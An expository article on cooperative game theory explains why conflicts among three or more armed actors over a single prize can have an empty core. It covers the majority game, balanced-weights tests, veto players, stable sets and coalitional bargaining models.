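# Empty cores in conflicts among three or more armed actors over a single prize

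## Why a third armed actor changes the problem

A core is empty when, however several parties divide something, some group of them could do better for all its members by acting on its own. The term comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups can gain by acting together. According to *Core stability in cooperative games* (Heller 2026), Donald Gillies introduced the core in his 1953 Princeton doctoral thesis, and Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik developed it in work on markets. Researchers studying war later adopted the concept because it distinguishes conflicts with two sides from those with more. Two armed rivals who know that fighting is costly have some split of the prize that both prefer to fighting, but three may have no stable split, even when the prize is money and nobody misjudges anybody's strength.

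### Two actors

Two actors, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and each loses 0.1 from the fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. These payoffs add up to 0.8, so settling would save the two actors 0.2 in total. Any division that gives A more than 0.5 and less than 0.7 leaves both better off than war. If A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, for example, each gets 0.1 more than it would expect from fighting.

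Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, worked this out in general form. If A wins with probability p and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, then both sides would rather accept any split that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B than fight. Political scientists call this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so lopsided odds shift the range but don't close it. The result rests on three assumptions: both sides know that there is one true probability of victory, neither is risk-seeking, and the prize is finely divisible. An explanation of war must therefore show why the two sides missed a deal that both would have preferred, as well as what each had to gain by fighting. Fearon's main answers were that states have reasons to misrepresent their strength or resolve, and that they cannot always commit to keeping a deal.

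### Three actors

Now add a third actor, C. Suppose that the three are equally strong, that any two are sure to defeat the third at negligible cost, and that two allies can agree in advance how to split what they win. Colman, in *Multi-person cooperative games*, credits the German sociologist Georg Simmel with first pointing out that a group of three can have a majority that outvotes one of its members, which is impossible in a group of two.

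If A, B and C each stand to get a third of the prize, A and B can reject that split, join forces and take half each. C then gets nothing, so it can offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4. That leaves A with nothing, and A can offer C more than 0.4.

| Standing division (A, B, C) | Who joins forces | New division |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | A and B | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | B and C | (0, 0.6, 0.4) |
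| (0, 0.6, 0.4) | A and C | (0.4, 0, 0.6) |
| (0.4, 0, 0.6) | A and B | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |

At every step, both partners get more than they had before. The last step restores the even split between A and B, and the cycle can repeat.

No proposal avoids this problem, and proving it takes three definitions. A coalition is any group of actors that acts together, from a single actor to all of them. A coalition blocks a proposed division if it can secure more for each of its members than the division gives them. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can block. Game theorists call this case the three-player majority game, and its core is empty. Let x, y and z be the shares of A, B and C, which sum to 1, and suppose that no pair can block this division.

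1. Each pair must already hold the whole prize, or it could seize the rest and share the gain: x + y ≥ 1, x + z ≥ 1 and y + z ≥ 1.
2. Adding the three inequalities gives 2(x + y + z) ≥ 3.
3. Since x + y + z = 1, this means 2 ≥ 3, which is false.

Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements II*, a set of lecture notes, has the same argument in letters. If each pair can secure an amount a, and all three together have b to divide, some division survives only when b is at least 3a/2. In the majority game that comes to 1.5, and Heller's numerical check finds the same figure: the three would need a prize half as large again to satisfy every pair at once. Read the other way, the formula gives a threshold. The trouble starts when a pair can secure more than two thirds of the prize. (With more actors, or unequal ones, the test needs balanced weights on overlapping coalitions.)

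Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, applied the case to states. Any treaty among three equal countries must give at least one of them a third or more of the total. The other two do better by refusing to sign, defeating that country with small losses, and splitting everything evenly. The remaining two can then reach an ordinary two-sided bargain. A court that enforced treaties would not help, because the problem arises before anyone has signed. Jackson and Morelli count this as a separate cause of war, alongside private information, the inability to commit, indivisible stakes, and leaders whose interests differ from those of their people. They add that a seemingly two-sided conflict can have the same structure within it, and suggest viewing the Israeli–Palestinian conflict as a bargain among many factions.

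Peace still saves the losses from fighting. Suppose that a pair loses 0.1 of the prize in fighting and that each pair is equally likely to form. Each actor then has two chances in three of ending up with 0.45, which is worth 0.30 on average, less than the 0.33 from an equal division. All three would therefore rather settle than leave the matter to chance. But once A and B have formed a pair, each can get 0.45 by fighting and only 0.33 from an equal division. Ray (2009), in *Remarks on the Initiation of Costly Conflict*, describes the same difficulty in a society split along several lines at once, such as class, region and religion. Some set of payments would buy off any one threatened conflict, but there may be no set that buys off all of them together. In Ray's model a group's prospects depend on how hard its opponents fight, so the standard theorems about the core do not apply directly,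 but the reasoning is similar. Ray also remarks that the usual confidence in bargaining often rests on there being only two parties.

### What counts as a single prize

A single prize here means a fixed total from which each actor wants as much as possible, so a larger share for one leaves less for the others. Oil revenue and territory are examples, as is control of a government to the extent that the winners can share out its benefits.

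A dispute over policy fits less well, since an actor may gain from someone else's victory if the two want similar things. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, found that a third state can destroy the bargaining range in these disputes too. In one worked case, three states want a policy set at 0, 0.1 and 1 on a line. The first would rather fight than accept anything above 0.36 and the third would rather fight than accept anything below 0.4, so no policy satisfies both. When the states want only shares of a divisible good, however, Gallop's model always has a peaceful division. This result differs from Jackson and Morelli's because the two models set up war differently. In Gallop's basic model, a war among all three is a free-for-all in which each state fights for itself, and two against one is never a sure win. In Ray's model, by contrast, divisible money is more dangerous than public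 goods such as the official standing of a religion, because small groups fight hard for their size when the winnings per head are large. How much the kind of prize matters, and in which direction, therefore depends on how a model turns strength into victory.

An older debate concerns prizes that cannot be divided. Fearon accepted that an indivisible stake, such as which prince should take a throne, could in principle make war rational, but he doubted that this explains many wars. States can link one issue to another, take turns, draw lots or pay one another, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that a bargaining range exists even for an indivisible prize, because war is itself a lottery and one that destroys value. If A would win an indivisible territory with probability p, and fighting would destroy a fraction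 d of its value, then war is worth p(1 − d) to A, while a peaceful draw at the same odds is worth p. The same holds for B, so both sides do better with the draw. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw may refuse to accept the result. Against this, Ron Hassner has argued that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and Stacie Goddard that territory comes to look indivisible through the way rivals justify their claims. Monica Toft has also used indivisible territory to explain ethnic violence.

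Whoever is right, the three-actor problem is different, and Powell's remedy does not solve it. Suppose that A, B and C agree to draw lots for a throne, with a one-in-three chance each. Before the draw, A and B can drive C out and toss a coin, which raises each of their chances to one half. C can then offer B a 60 percent chance, and the offers continue in the same cycle as in the table above. The actors can rebargain over chances of winning the whole prize, or over cash payments, just as they can over shares of it.

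### What an empty core leaves open

An empty core means only that every division of the prize has some coalition able to overturn it, so it does not by itself forecast war. Ray writes in lecture notes that the core "makes no prediction when it is empty", and that something still has to happen.

The result may be a series of shifting deals. In a model by Kalandrakis (2001), three legislators divide a new dollar in every period. One of them, chosen at random, proposes a division, and if a majority does not prefer it, the previous period's division stands. *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game*, the later version of this work, shows that from some period onward the proposer takes the whole dollar every time, regardless of how patient the players are or which division they started with. A legislator who gets nothing under the standing division loses nothing by voting for another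 that also gives them nothing, so the prize changes hands repeatedly without a fight.

C may also lose out without any fighting. Once A and B have formed a firm alliance, there are only two sides, and the arithmetic for two actors applies again. If the pair is certain to win but would lose 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.9 to the pair and a negative amount to C. Any settlement that leaves C a share smaller than 0.1 is then better for everyone than war. This exclusion by threat is harsh on C, but it is peaceful as long as the alliance holds.

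Agreement can also be delayed. Ray's lecture notes describe a bargaining game with four players, one of them weak. Any two of the other three can make 100 together, but each can make only 50 with the weak player. When the weak player has to make the first offer, it does best to propose something the others will refuse, wait for two of them to pair off, and then deal with the remaining player on more equal terms. Ray warns against taking this delay too seriously, since it would disappear if the weak player could pass the turn to someone else.

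People sometimes agree even when the core is empty. Szopa (2014), in *Equitable Distribution in a Three Players Problem*, ran an experiment on such a game and found that three-way agreements were still the most probable result. Most militarised disputes among more than two states also stopped short of war, although Gallop reports that they had about a 15 percent chance of becoming wars, against 2 percent for disputes between two. Part of that gap may arise because grave crises draw in more states.

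### Three assumptions about fighting

The proof is correct. Whether it describes a real conflict depends on what a pair of actors can secure by fighting, and the majority game makes three assumptions about that.

- Coalitions win for certain. If two equal actors beat a third only two times in three, which is what odds in proportion to numbers would give, they can expect two thirds of the prize. An equal division already gives them that much, and they have no reason to overturn it.
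- Fighting is cheap. A pair that uses up more than a third of the prize in winning has less than two thirds left to share, and again the equal division stands.
- Allies keep their bargains. A will join B for half of the prize only if A expects B to hand that half over once C is gone. *Olson vs. Coase* models allies who must fight each other for the prize after they have beaten the third party, and finds that no two of the three want an alliance at all. This holds both when the three differ in strength but have equally distant preferences, and when they are equally strong and some have preferences closer together. The study concludes that the usual starting point, that a coalition is worth at least as much as its parts, is itself suspect.

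## The mathematical test for a stable division

Certain victory, fighting that destroys little, and reliable allies matter because each raises the total that a pair of actors can secure on its own. Game theorists call this total the coalition's worth and write it v(S) for a coalition S. The worth of all the actors together, v(N), is the whole prize, or 1, because a settlement among everyone destroys nothing. Given the worth of every coalition, a theorem from the 1960s determines whether a stable division exists.

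A division is in the core if the shares add up to v(N) and the members of each coalition S together get at least v(S). Checking coalitions one at a time cannot show whether such a division exists. In the majority game, giving everything to A satisfies the pairs AB and AC, which each hold the whole prize, but not BC. Moving the prize to B satisfies BC but leaves A and C with nothing. Any two of the pairs' demands can be met together, but all three cannot, so a test has to add them up.

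### Balanced weights

The theorem adds up the coalitions' values using balanced weights. Each coalition smaller than the whole group gets a weight of zero or more, and for each actor the weights of the coalitions containing that actor must sum to one. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, interprets the weights as shares of time. A coalition with weight 1/2 is active half the time, and all its members spend that half in it. For example, three actors A, B and C can form pairs with weight 1/2 each. A then spends half its time with B and half with C, while B and C spend their remaining halves with each other.

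Olga Bondareva (1963) and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, each proved that the core is non-empty exactly when no system of balanced weights makes the weighted sum of coalition worths exceed v(N). If each weight is read as the fraction of time a coalition is active, this means that all the actors together must be able to produce at least as much as they could by dividing their time among smaller coalitions. The three-player majority game fails this test because each pair can secure 1, so the three pairs produce 1.5 when each is active half the time, while all three actors together can secure only 1.

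One direction of the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that some division is in the core, and take any balanced weights.

1. The members of each coalition S together get at least v(S).
2. Multiply both sides by the weight of S, and add up the results for all coalitions. On the right is the weighted sum of worths.
3. On the left, each actor's share appears once for every coalition containing that actor, multiplied by that coalition's weight. These weights sum to one, so each share counts exactly once, and the left side is simply v(N).

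If a stable division exists, the weighted sum of coalition values cannot exceed v(N). A single set of balanced weights with a larger sum therefore proves that no stable division exists.

The proof of the other direction starts with the smallest prize that would satisfy every coalition at once. Finding it is a linear programme, a problem of minimising or maximising a sum under linear restrictions. Every linear programme has a partner called its dual. In this dual, each coalition's demand becomes a weight, each actor's share becomes the rule that the weights of that actor's coalitions sum to one, and the aim is to maximise the weighted sum of worths. The two problems always have the same answer, which in the majority game is 1.5. So if no balanced weights push the sum above v(N), the existing prize is large enough to satisfy every coalition. Ray proves this direction geometrically in *Lecture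 Notes on Binding Agreements*, by fitting a flat surface between two convex sets that share no point.

There are infinitely many systems of balanced weights, but only a finite number need checking. A collection of coalitions is minimal if balanced weights exist for it but not for any smaller part of it, and each minimal collection has only one possible set of weights. If the minimal collections pass the test, all the others do too. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2025) point out in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics* that the list of minimal collections depends only on the number of actors, so one list works for every game of that size. They generated the lists by computer for up to seven actors. Ray adds that in games where separate coalitions never lose by merging, only the minimal collections in which every two coalitions share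 a member need checking. For three actors, that leaves only the test with weight 1/2 on each pair.

With four actors, the test can detect an empty core even when no two opposing sides have claims that add up to more than the prize. Suppose that A is strong and B, C and D are weaker. A and any one ally can secure 0.5 of the prize, and the three weaker actors together can secure 0.8. Neither A alone nor any two of the weaker actors can secure anything. One of the minimal collections that Laplace Mermoud and colleagues give as an example puts weight 1/3 on each pair containing A and 2/3 on the other three actors together. The weighted sum is 0.5 + 0.533 = 1.033, which is more than the whole prize, so the core is empty. If the three weaker actors could secure only 0.75, the sum would be exactly 1, and a division into equal quarters would satisfy all of these coalitions.

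### Equal actors

For three equal actors, weights of 1/2 on each pair give the same limit as before, two thirds of the prize. With unequal actors, the same weights require the worths of the three pairs to add up to no more than 2. One pair can secure far more than two thirds of the prize as long as the other pairs secure less. If A and B can secure 0.9, A and C 0.8, and B and C 0.2, the total is 1.9, and a division that gives A 0.8, B 0.15 and C 0.05 is stable.

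For larger groups of equals, where a coalition's worth depends only on its size, Ray's rule is that the core is non-empty exactly when no coalition can secure more per head than everyone together. An equal division then satisfies every coalition. If coalitions of some size can secure more per head, putting equal weights on all coalitions of that size shows that the core is empty. With five actors, for example, there are ten coalitions of three, and each actor belongs to six of them, so each coalition gets weight 1/6. The weighted sum is 10/6 of what three actors can secure, which stays within the prize only if they can secure at most 3/5 of it.

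If any m of n equal actors can win, the limit is m/n. When m is a bare majority, the limit falls towards one half as n grows.

| Actors (n) | Bare majority (m) | Most that m actors can secure if a stable division is to exist (m/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.600 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.571 |
| 21 | 11 | 0.524 |
| 101 | 51 | 0.505 |

Stability depends on whether any coalition can expect a larger share of the prize than its share of the membership. If a bare majority can secure 0.63 of the prize, three actors have a stable division because the majority is two-thirds of the membership, but five do not because it is only three-fifths. Larger groups are not always less stable, since three actors against two have a smaller advantage than two against one and may well expect to win less often.

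Coalitions of every size must also pass the test. Suppose that among five actors, three would probably do badly fighting the other two, but four would almost certainly defeat the fifth, with losses equal to a tenth of the prize. The four can secure about 0.9, which is above their limit of 0.8, so the core is empty even though no three actors would want to fight the other two.

### Winning or losing outright

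In a win-or-lose game, every coalition is worth either 1 or 0, and adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. A veto player is an actor without whom no coalition can win. A win-or-lose game has a non-empty core exactly when it has a veto player. *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* (2012) presents this result as a folklore theorem.

If there is a veto player, giving that actor the whole prize is a stable division. Every winning coalition contains the veto player and so already holds everything, so none can gain by blocking. If there is no veto player, any n − 1 of the n actors can win together. Each actor belongs to n − 1 of these coalitions, so weights of 1/(n − 1) are balanced. The weighted sum of the coalitions' values is n/(n − 1), which is more than 1, so the core is empty.

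*Computing the Least-core and Nucleolus for Threshold Cardinality Matching Games* (2014) notes that veto players can be found by removing each actor in turn and checking whether all the rest together would lose. If several actors have a veto, the core consists of all the ways to share the whole prize among them, with nothing for anyone else.

*The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (2009) defines a weighted voting game as one in which each actor has a weight and a coalition wins if its combined weight reaches a threshold. Armed strength is a natural choice for the weight. Suppose winning takes more than half of the total strength.

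| Strengths of A, B, C and D | Strength of B, C and D together | Veto player | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 2, 1 | 5 out of 11 | A | A gets everything |
| 5, 2, 2, 1 | 5 out of 10 | A | A gets everything |
| 4, 2, 2, 1 | 5 out of 9 | none | empty |

Suppose A, B, C and D have a combined strength of 10, and whatever strength A does not have is split equally among the other three. With a strength of 6, A is stronger than the others together and needs no ally. With a strength of 5, A needs an ally because half is not enough, but any of the three will do, and they cannot win without A. If B asks for a share, A can turn to C or D. With a strength of 4, A is still twice as strong as any rival, but the other three can defeat A together, and no division is stable. Smaller differences in strength may have no effect. Among three actors with strengths of 4, 3 and 2, any two can beat the third, just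 as if all three were equal.

A higher threshold gives more actors a veto. If defence is so much easier than attack that a coalition needs more than two thirds of the total strength, three equal actors each have a veto, because any two of them hold exactly two thirds. Every division among them is therefore stable. With strengths of 4, 4 and 1, only the two strong actors have a veto, and they can share the prize between them in any proportion. These stable divisions need not be fair, since the weak actor gets nothing only because it has no way to object.

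A division can also be stable because allies may fail to turn up. *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* gives each member of a coalition some probability of failing to take part. Adding this risk never empties a non-empty core, and it can make the core non-empty in a game without a veto player. Suppose that in the majority game each actor turns up with probability r, independently of the others, and that a coalition wins if at least two of its members do. A pair then wins with probability r², and all three together win with probability 3r² − 2r³. The core is non-empty if the pair's probability is at most two thirds of the trio's, which is true when r is at most 3/4, because the third member is a useful spare when allies are unreliable. At r = 0.7 a pair is worth 0.49, below the two-thirds limit of 0.52, while at r = 0.9 it is worth 0.81, above the limit of 0.65. If the prize already exists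 and the three need only agree to share it, their joint worth is 1, and the core is non-empty up to an r of about 0.82.

### When a coalition's worth depends on outsiders

The theorem takes as given one number for each coalition, its worth. Serrano notes that this assumes outsiders cannot prevent a coalition from getting its worth. In armed conflict they usually can. They may unite against the attackers, fight separately, surrender, or destroy part of the prize. Before applying the test, one has to decide what a coalition expects outsiders to do, and game theorists have three standard answers.

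- In the alpha version, a coalition's worth is what it can guarantee its members whatever the outsiders do. The coalition in effect commits itself first, and the outsiders then respond as harmfully as they can.
- In the beta version, a coalition's worth is what the outsiders cannot prevent it from getting. They commit themselves first, and the coalition responds.
- In the gamma version, the outsiders do not combine. Each does what is best for itself, given what the coalition and the other outsiders are doing.

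Each version has its own core, which is the set of divisions that no coalition can block when it judges its prospects in that way. Okada, in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in General n-Person Cooperative Games*, defines the alpha and beta versions and notes that they coincide when actors can freely transfer payoffs to one another, as with money. Otherwise a coalition may be able to secure more under beta than under alpha, and so block more divisions. The gamma version comes from *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities* (Chander and Tulkens, 1997), a study of pollution that crosses borders.

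Committing first can be an advantage. *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games* (Atay and Trudeau, 2024) studies situations in which one group's actions limit what others can do. When groups harm one another in this way, a coalition's best case is always to choose before the outsiders, and its worst case is to choose after them. Seizing ground before a rival can occupy it would be a military example.

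The choice of version of the test can reverse the result. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, gives an example with three identical firms. A cartel of all three earns 36, so at least one firm gets 12 or less. If that firm leaves and the other two stay together, it earns 16, so it should leave. If the others flood the market to punish it, it earns nothing, so it should accept any offer to stay. If the others also separate, it earns 9, so it should stay as long as it gets at least that much. Ray considers the last case the right one because the two remaining firms would earn only 16 between them by staying together, so one of them would get 8 or less and could earn 9 by leaving.

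The alpha version makes most sense when one side's loss is always the other's gain, because outsiders then hurt the coalition by looking after themselves. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devoted more than half of their 1944 book, which founded game theory, to games of this kind. When they extended the method to other games, they admitted that the outsiders' desire to do harm was "by no means obvious". They argued that threats of harm could still extract compensation, and ultimately justified the method by its success in examples. Ray finds this defence unconvincing, and Okada cites a long-standing criticism that the alpha and beta versions rely on threats that are not credible.

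Fighting over a single prize is close to the case that suits the alpha version, but war also destroys things. Suppose any two of three actors can defeat the third and keep 0.9 of the prize between them, or 0.5 if the loser wrecks part of it. Under the alpha version, each pair is worth 0.5, which is below two thirds, so the equal division is stable. Under the gamma version, the loser doesn't wreck the prize because it gains nothing by doing so. Each pair is then worth 0.9, and the core is empty. A stable division therefore exists in this example only if the loser's threat to wreck the prize is believable.

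The gamma version can err in the opposite direction, because it rules out an alliance among the outsiders. Suppose that fighting costs nothing and that, when five equal actors fight as two united sides, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the actors. Three against two then win with probability 3/5, which is exactly the share an equal division gives them, so that division is stable. If the two outsiders fight separately and the three can defeat them one at a time, the three can secure the whole prize and the core is empty, even though the two would have every reason to help each other.

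### The garbage game

Actors can lack a stable division even when they have nothing to win. *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities* (Shapley and Shubik 1969) describes a group of neighbours who each have a bag of garbage and must leave it in somebody's yard. If a coalition forms, its members dump all their bags on the outsiders, and the outsiders dump all theirs on the coalition. If everyone joins, there are no outsiders, so the group keeps every bag. Each bag counts as a loss of 1, and the neighbours can compensate one another with money.

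With three neighbours, a pair ends up with one bag and is worth −1, while all three together are worth −3. Weights of 1/2 on each pair give −1.5, which is more than −3, so the core is empty. However the three share the burden, some pair bears at least two bags' worth, and that pair could cut its burden to one by dumping its bags on the third neighbour. With only two neighbours, an agreement that each bears the burden of one bag is stable, because either neighbour acting alone would still receive the other's bag.

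The three-neighbour game is the majority game in a different form. A neighbour standing alone against the other two would get two bags. Against that baseline, a pair saves three bags because it gets one instead of four, and all three together save three because they have three instead of six. A pair can therefore save as much as the whole group, just as a pair in the majority game can secure the whole prize. In larger groups, any coalition of more than half the neighbours has fewer bags per head if it dumps its bags on the others than if everyone keeps one.

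The calculation already assumes that the outsiders retaliate fully, and their threat is credible because they want to get rid of their garbage anyway. The threat doesn't deter a large coalition because the few outsiders have few bags to throw back, and the coalition can spread the damage among its members.

Spreading the damage takes money or some other means of compensation. In *Buck-passing Dumping in a Pure Exchange Game of Bads*, Abe (2020) examines a version without payments, in which the neighbours choose where each bag goes and may keep their own. Suppose three neighbours each have one bag and keep it. If two of them dump on the third, the third can throw its bag at either one, leaving that neighbour no better off than before. The pair can't guarantee that both members gain, so keeping one's own bag is stable under the alpha version. Abe reports that in this kind of game the alpha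 and beta cores are always the same and never empty, while the gamma core is always empty.

Some stable outcomes are harsh. When the neighbours start with 3, 12 and 15 units of garbage, one alpha-stable outcome is for the two with the most to dump all of theirs on the third, which ends up with 27 units. The victim cannot prevent this alone, and anyone who joined the victim would risk becoming the target.

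Ambec and Kervinio (2014), in *Cooperative decision-making for the provision of a locally undesirable facility*, use another variant to show that an efficient deal can collapse. One bag in a yard does damage of 1, but two or three bags do damage of only 2. The efficient solution is to put all three bags in one yard, at a total cost of 2, and compensate the host. However that cost is divided, some pair of neighbours bears at least 4/3 of it. That pair can reduce its combined cost to at most 1 by dumping on the third neighbour, whose cost is then 2, which makes the total 3. Ambec and Kervinio present this as a limit on the Coase theorem, the claim that parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient deal whoever holds the legal rights.

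The result depends on each neighbour being free to dump on the others without their consent. If consent were required, a pair acting alone would have to keep its own two bags at a cost of 2, and a single neighbour would bear a cost of 1. Sharing the efficient cost equally, at 2/3 each, would then satisfy everyone. Armed actors have a right to refuse only if somebody can enforce it.

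## What theory predicts when every division can be overturned

The core excludes every division in the three-player majority game, so it cannot predict which one will occur. Several other theories do make predictions, and in most of them two actors share the prize while the third gets little or nothing. The theories differ on how the partners split it and whether the partnership lasts, and only some predict that part of the prize is wasted.

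### Stable sets

The earliest answer is the stable set, which von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced in their 1944 book, before the core was defined. They judged whole sets of divisions instead of single ones. One division overturns another if some coalition can secure what the first gives its members and all of them gain from the change. In a stable set, no division overturns another, and every division outside the set is overturned by at least one inside it.

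In the majority game, the three half-and-half splits form a stable set: (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2).

- Moving from one of these splits to another benefits only the actor who had nothing. One partner keeps the same half and the other loses everything, so no pair gains.
- In any other division, at least two actors hold less than half. (If two held half or more, they would hold exactly half each, and the division would be in the set.) Those two can join forces and take half each.

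C can still offer B 0.6 to abandon A. But the resulting division, (0, 0.6, 0.4), is outside the stable set, and A and C would overturn it by taking half each, leaving B with nothing. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, explain that a division can count as stable even though some coalition could overturn it, because the coalition's gain would not last. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called a stable set a "standard of behavior", a convention about which divisions are acceptable.

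Other conventions treat the actors unequally. In one type, C's share is fixed at some amount c below one half, and A and B can divide the remaining 1 − c in any way. Within this set, A can gain only at B's expense and C's share never changes, so no pair can gain by moving from one division to another. From any division outside the set, some pair can gain by moving into it. If C has more than c, A and B can both gain by cutting C back to c. If C has less than c, C can gain by partnering with an actor who holds less than 1 − c. At least one of A and B must hold less than that, because otherwise they would together have more than the whole prize. The argument fails at c = 1/2 because, when A and B hold half each, C cannot take half and still offer either of them more.

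Every division gives at least one actor less than half, so every division belongs to some stable set of this kind. The theory therefore gives a definite prediction only if the analyst already knows which convention the actors follow.

In the supplement to *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, Ray and Vohra (2019) describe a counterpart to the half-and-half splits for unequal actors. Each actor is assigned a share, chosen so that the shares in every minimal winning coalition (one that would lose if any member left) add up to the whole prize. When such a coalition wins, its members get their shares and outsiders get nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that these divisions form a stable set if one side wins whenever the actors split into two camps.

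In the earlier example, A, B, C and D have strengths of 4, 2, 2 and 1. A can win with any one ally, and B, C and D can win together. The only demands that work are 2/3 of the prize for A and 1/3 for each of the others. D has half the strength of B but can demand the same share, because it is just as useful an ally.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern hoped to prove that every game has a stable set. William Lucas disproved this in 1968 with a ten-player game that has none, as Ray and Vohra (2015) recount in the supplement to *The Farsighted Stable Set*. Stable sets take other forms when wealth adds to strength.

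### Who makes the next offer

A stable set does not specify who proposes what to whom. David Baron and John Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989) adds an order of moves. In each round, a randomly chosen actor proposes a division, and the game ends if a majority accepts. Otherwise a new round begins, and the delay reduces the prize to a fraction δ of its previous value. With three equal actors who use the same strategy in every round, the shares can be derived in three steps.

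1. Before chance picks a proposer, all three are in the same position, so each expects 1/3.
2. An actor who rejects an offer expects δ/3 from the next round, and so accepts anything from δ/3 upwards.
3. The proposer needs only one other vote. It offers δ/3 to one actor, picked at random, gives the other nothing and keeps 1 − δ/3.

With three actors and almost no loss from delay, the shares are close to 2/3 for the proposer, 1/3 for a partner and 0 for the third actor. Experimenters have tested this prediction on people. With five actors, the proposer gives two others 1/5 each for their votes and keeps 3/5. In the three-actor game, the partner accepts 1/3 even though the excluded actor would offer more, because the excluded actor can't make an offer until the partner has refused. A partner who refuses faces equal chances of 2/3, 1/3 and nothing, which average 1/3. A deal in this game is final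 once two actors agree, but in Kalandrakis's game each division lasts only until the next proposal, and the proposer eventually takes everything.

In *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games*, Moldovanu (1992) instead has whoever rejects a proposal make the next one. An actor who refuses no longer risks missing a turn, and the proposer's advantage disappears. Moldovanu also lets actors change their plans jointly, as long as none of them would then want to change plans again.

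Under these rules, an empty core leads to a coalition of two, and the third actor gets nothing. Each partner receives its amount from the outside-options vector, the unique list of three amounts in which any two add up to what that pair can secure. In the majority game, each amount is 1/2. If A and B can instead secure 0.9, A and C 0.8, and B and C 0.5, the amounts are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. A gets 0.6 with either partner, so it has no reason to prefer one. The three amounts add up to 1.1, so a prize of 1 is too small to give all three actors their amounts. If the pairs could still secure only what they can now, a stable division would require a prize of at least 1.1.

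The proof covers only three actors who respond the same way whenever the same situation recurs. Moldovanu notes that a great many outcomes become possible without this restriction on strategies. For larger groups with an empty core, it is unclear whether an equilibrium of this kind exists.

### Looking ahead

B already needs some foresight to refuse 0.6. Ariel Rubinstein's *Stability of Decision Systems* (1980) defines this caution as refusing to support a change if some majority could then make a further change that leaves the actor worse off than at the start.

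In the majority game, this caution protects nearly every division. If A and B abandoned an equal three-way division to take half each, C could then offer B 0.6 of the prize and leave A with nothing, so A declines. The same reasoning applies whenever at least two actors hold something, because every pair then includes someone with something to lose whose partner might defect. Only a division that gives everything to one actor can still be overturned, since the other two have nothing to lose.

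This caution is extreme, because an actor gives up a sure gain for fear of a single possible reply, however unlikely. Two other definitions, John Harsanyi's and Michael Chwe's versions of farsighted stability, are almost as permissive. Chander (2015) shows in *An Infinitely Farsighted Stable Set* that when the core is empty, both admit every division in the interior of the feasible range, so they predict very little.

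Harsanyi argued in 1974 that foresight can also encourage a move, because a coalition may accept a bad division now if it expects the next step to bring a better one. Ray and Vohra agreed but objected that Harsanyi let a coalition dictate how outsiders divide what remains. In their version, no coalition has that control. One division overturns another if a chain of moves leads from the second to the first and every coalition that moves along the way ends up better off than when it moved. A farsighted stable set meets the two conditions for a stable set under this new meaning of "overturn".

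Ray and Vohra proved that such sets exist in win-or-lose games with an empty core, as long as two opposing coalitions can't both win. They left open whether such sets exist in games in general. In the majority game, the three half-and-half splits pass this test too. So do the sets that give C a fixed share, but the share must now be positive, because if C gets nothing, the agreement is between A and B alone, and either can break it by walking out and then hold out for a better split. If C has a share, the other two can carry on without whoever walks out.

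Farsighted actors may even bring down an agreement with no replacement ready. Ray and Vohra give an example with five equal actors, any four of whom can win. Three hold a third of the prize each, and two hold nothing. Those two cannot win alone, but the other three cannot win without at least one of them. When the two withdraw, the agreement collapses, and they form a new coalition with two of the original three that gives each member a quarter. The two from the original three join because they now have nothing. The theory leaves out losses suffered while no agreement is in force, which could be considerable among armed actors.

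Dutta and Vohra, in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, point out that the definition requires each coalition in the chain to gain, but not to make its best move. Ray and Vohra show how much this can matter in a game equivalent to the one with strengths of 4, 2, 2 and 1. Suppose A holds 0.64, D holds 0.36, and B and C hold nothing. The predicted next step is for A to take 2/3 in an alliance with B or C, which leaves D with nothing. But D can first walk out and give up its share. If the other three split D's 0.36 equally, A holds 0.76 while B and C hold 0.12 each. B, C and D can then all gain by uniting against A, which leaves D with 1/3 instead of nothing.

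Ray and Vohra say this problem does not affect the half-and-half splits among three equals. Newton (2020) later found a counterexample to a lemma in the proof of their main theorem, and an extra condition that repairs it, in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited*.

### One sharing rule for every coalition

In 1950, John Nash proposed that two bargainers choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over having no agreement. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, extended this idea to groups whose members can leave together. The group maximises the same product, but only among divisions that no coalition can block. No such division exists when the core is empty, so Ray and Vohra added a consistency requirement that a coalition that leaves must divide its winnings by the same rule.

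*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) gives an example in which each pair can secure 0.8 and all three actors together can secure 1. The core is empty because 0.8 is more than two thirds. A pair that left would have to split its 0.8 equally, so it gains by leaving only if both members have less than 0.4. No pair therefore gains by leaving a division that gives two actors at least 0.4 each. Among these divisions, the product of the three shares is largest when they are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, in any order. If pairs can secure the whole prize, the same reasoning gives the half-and-half splits again.

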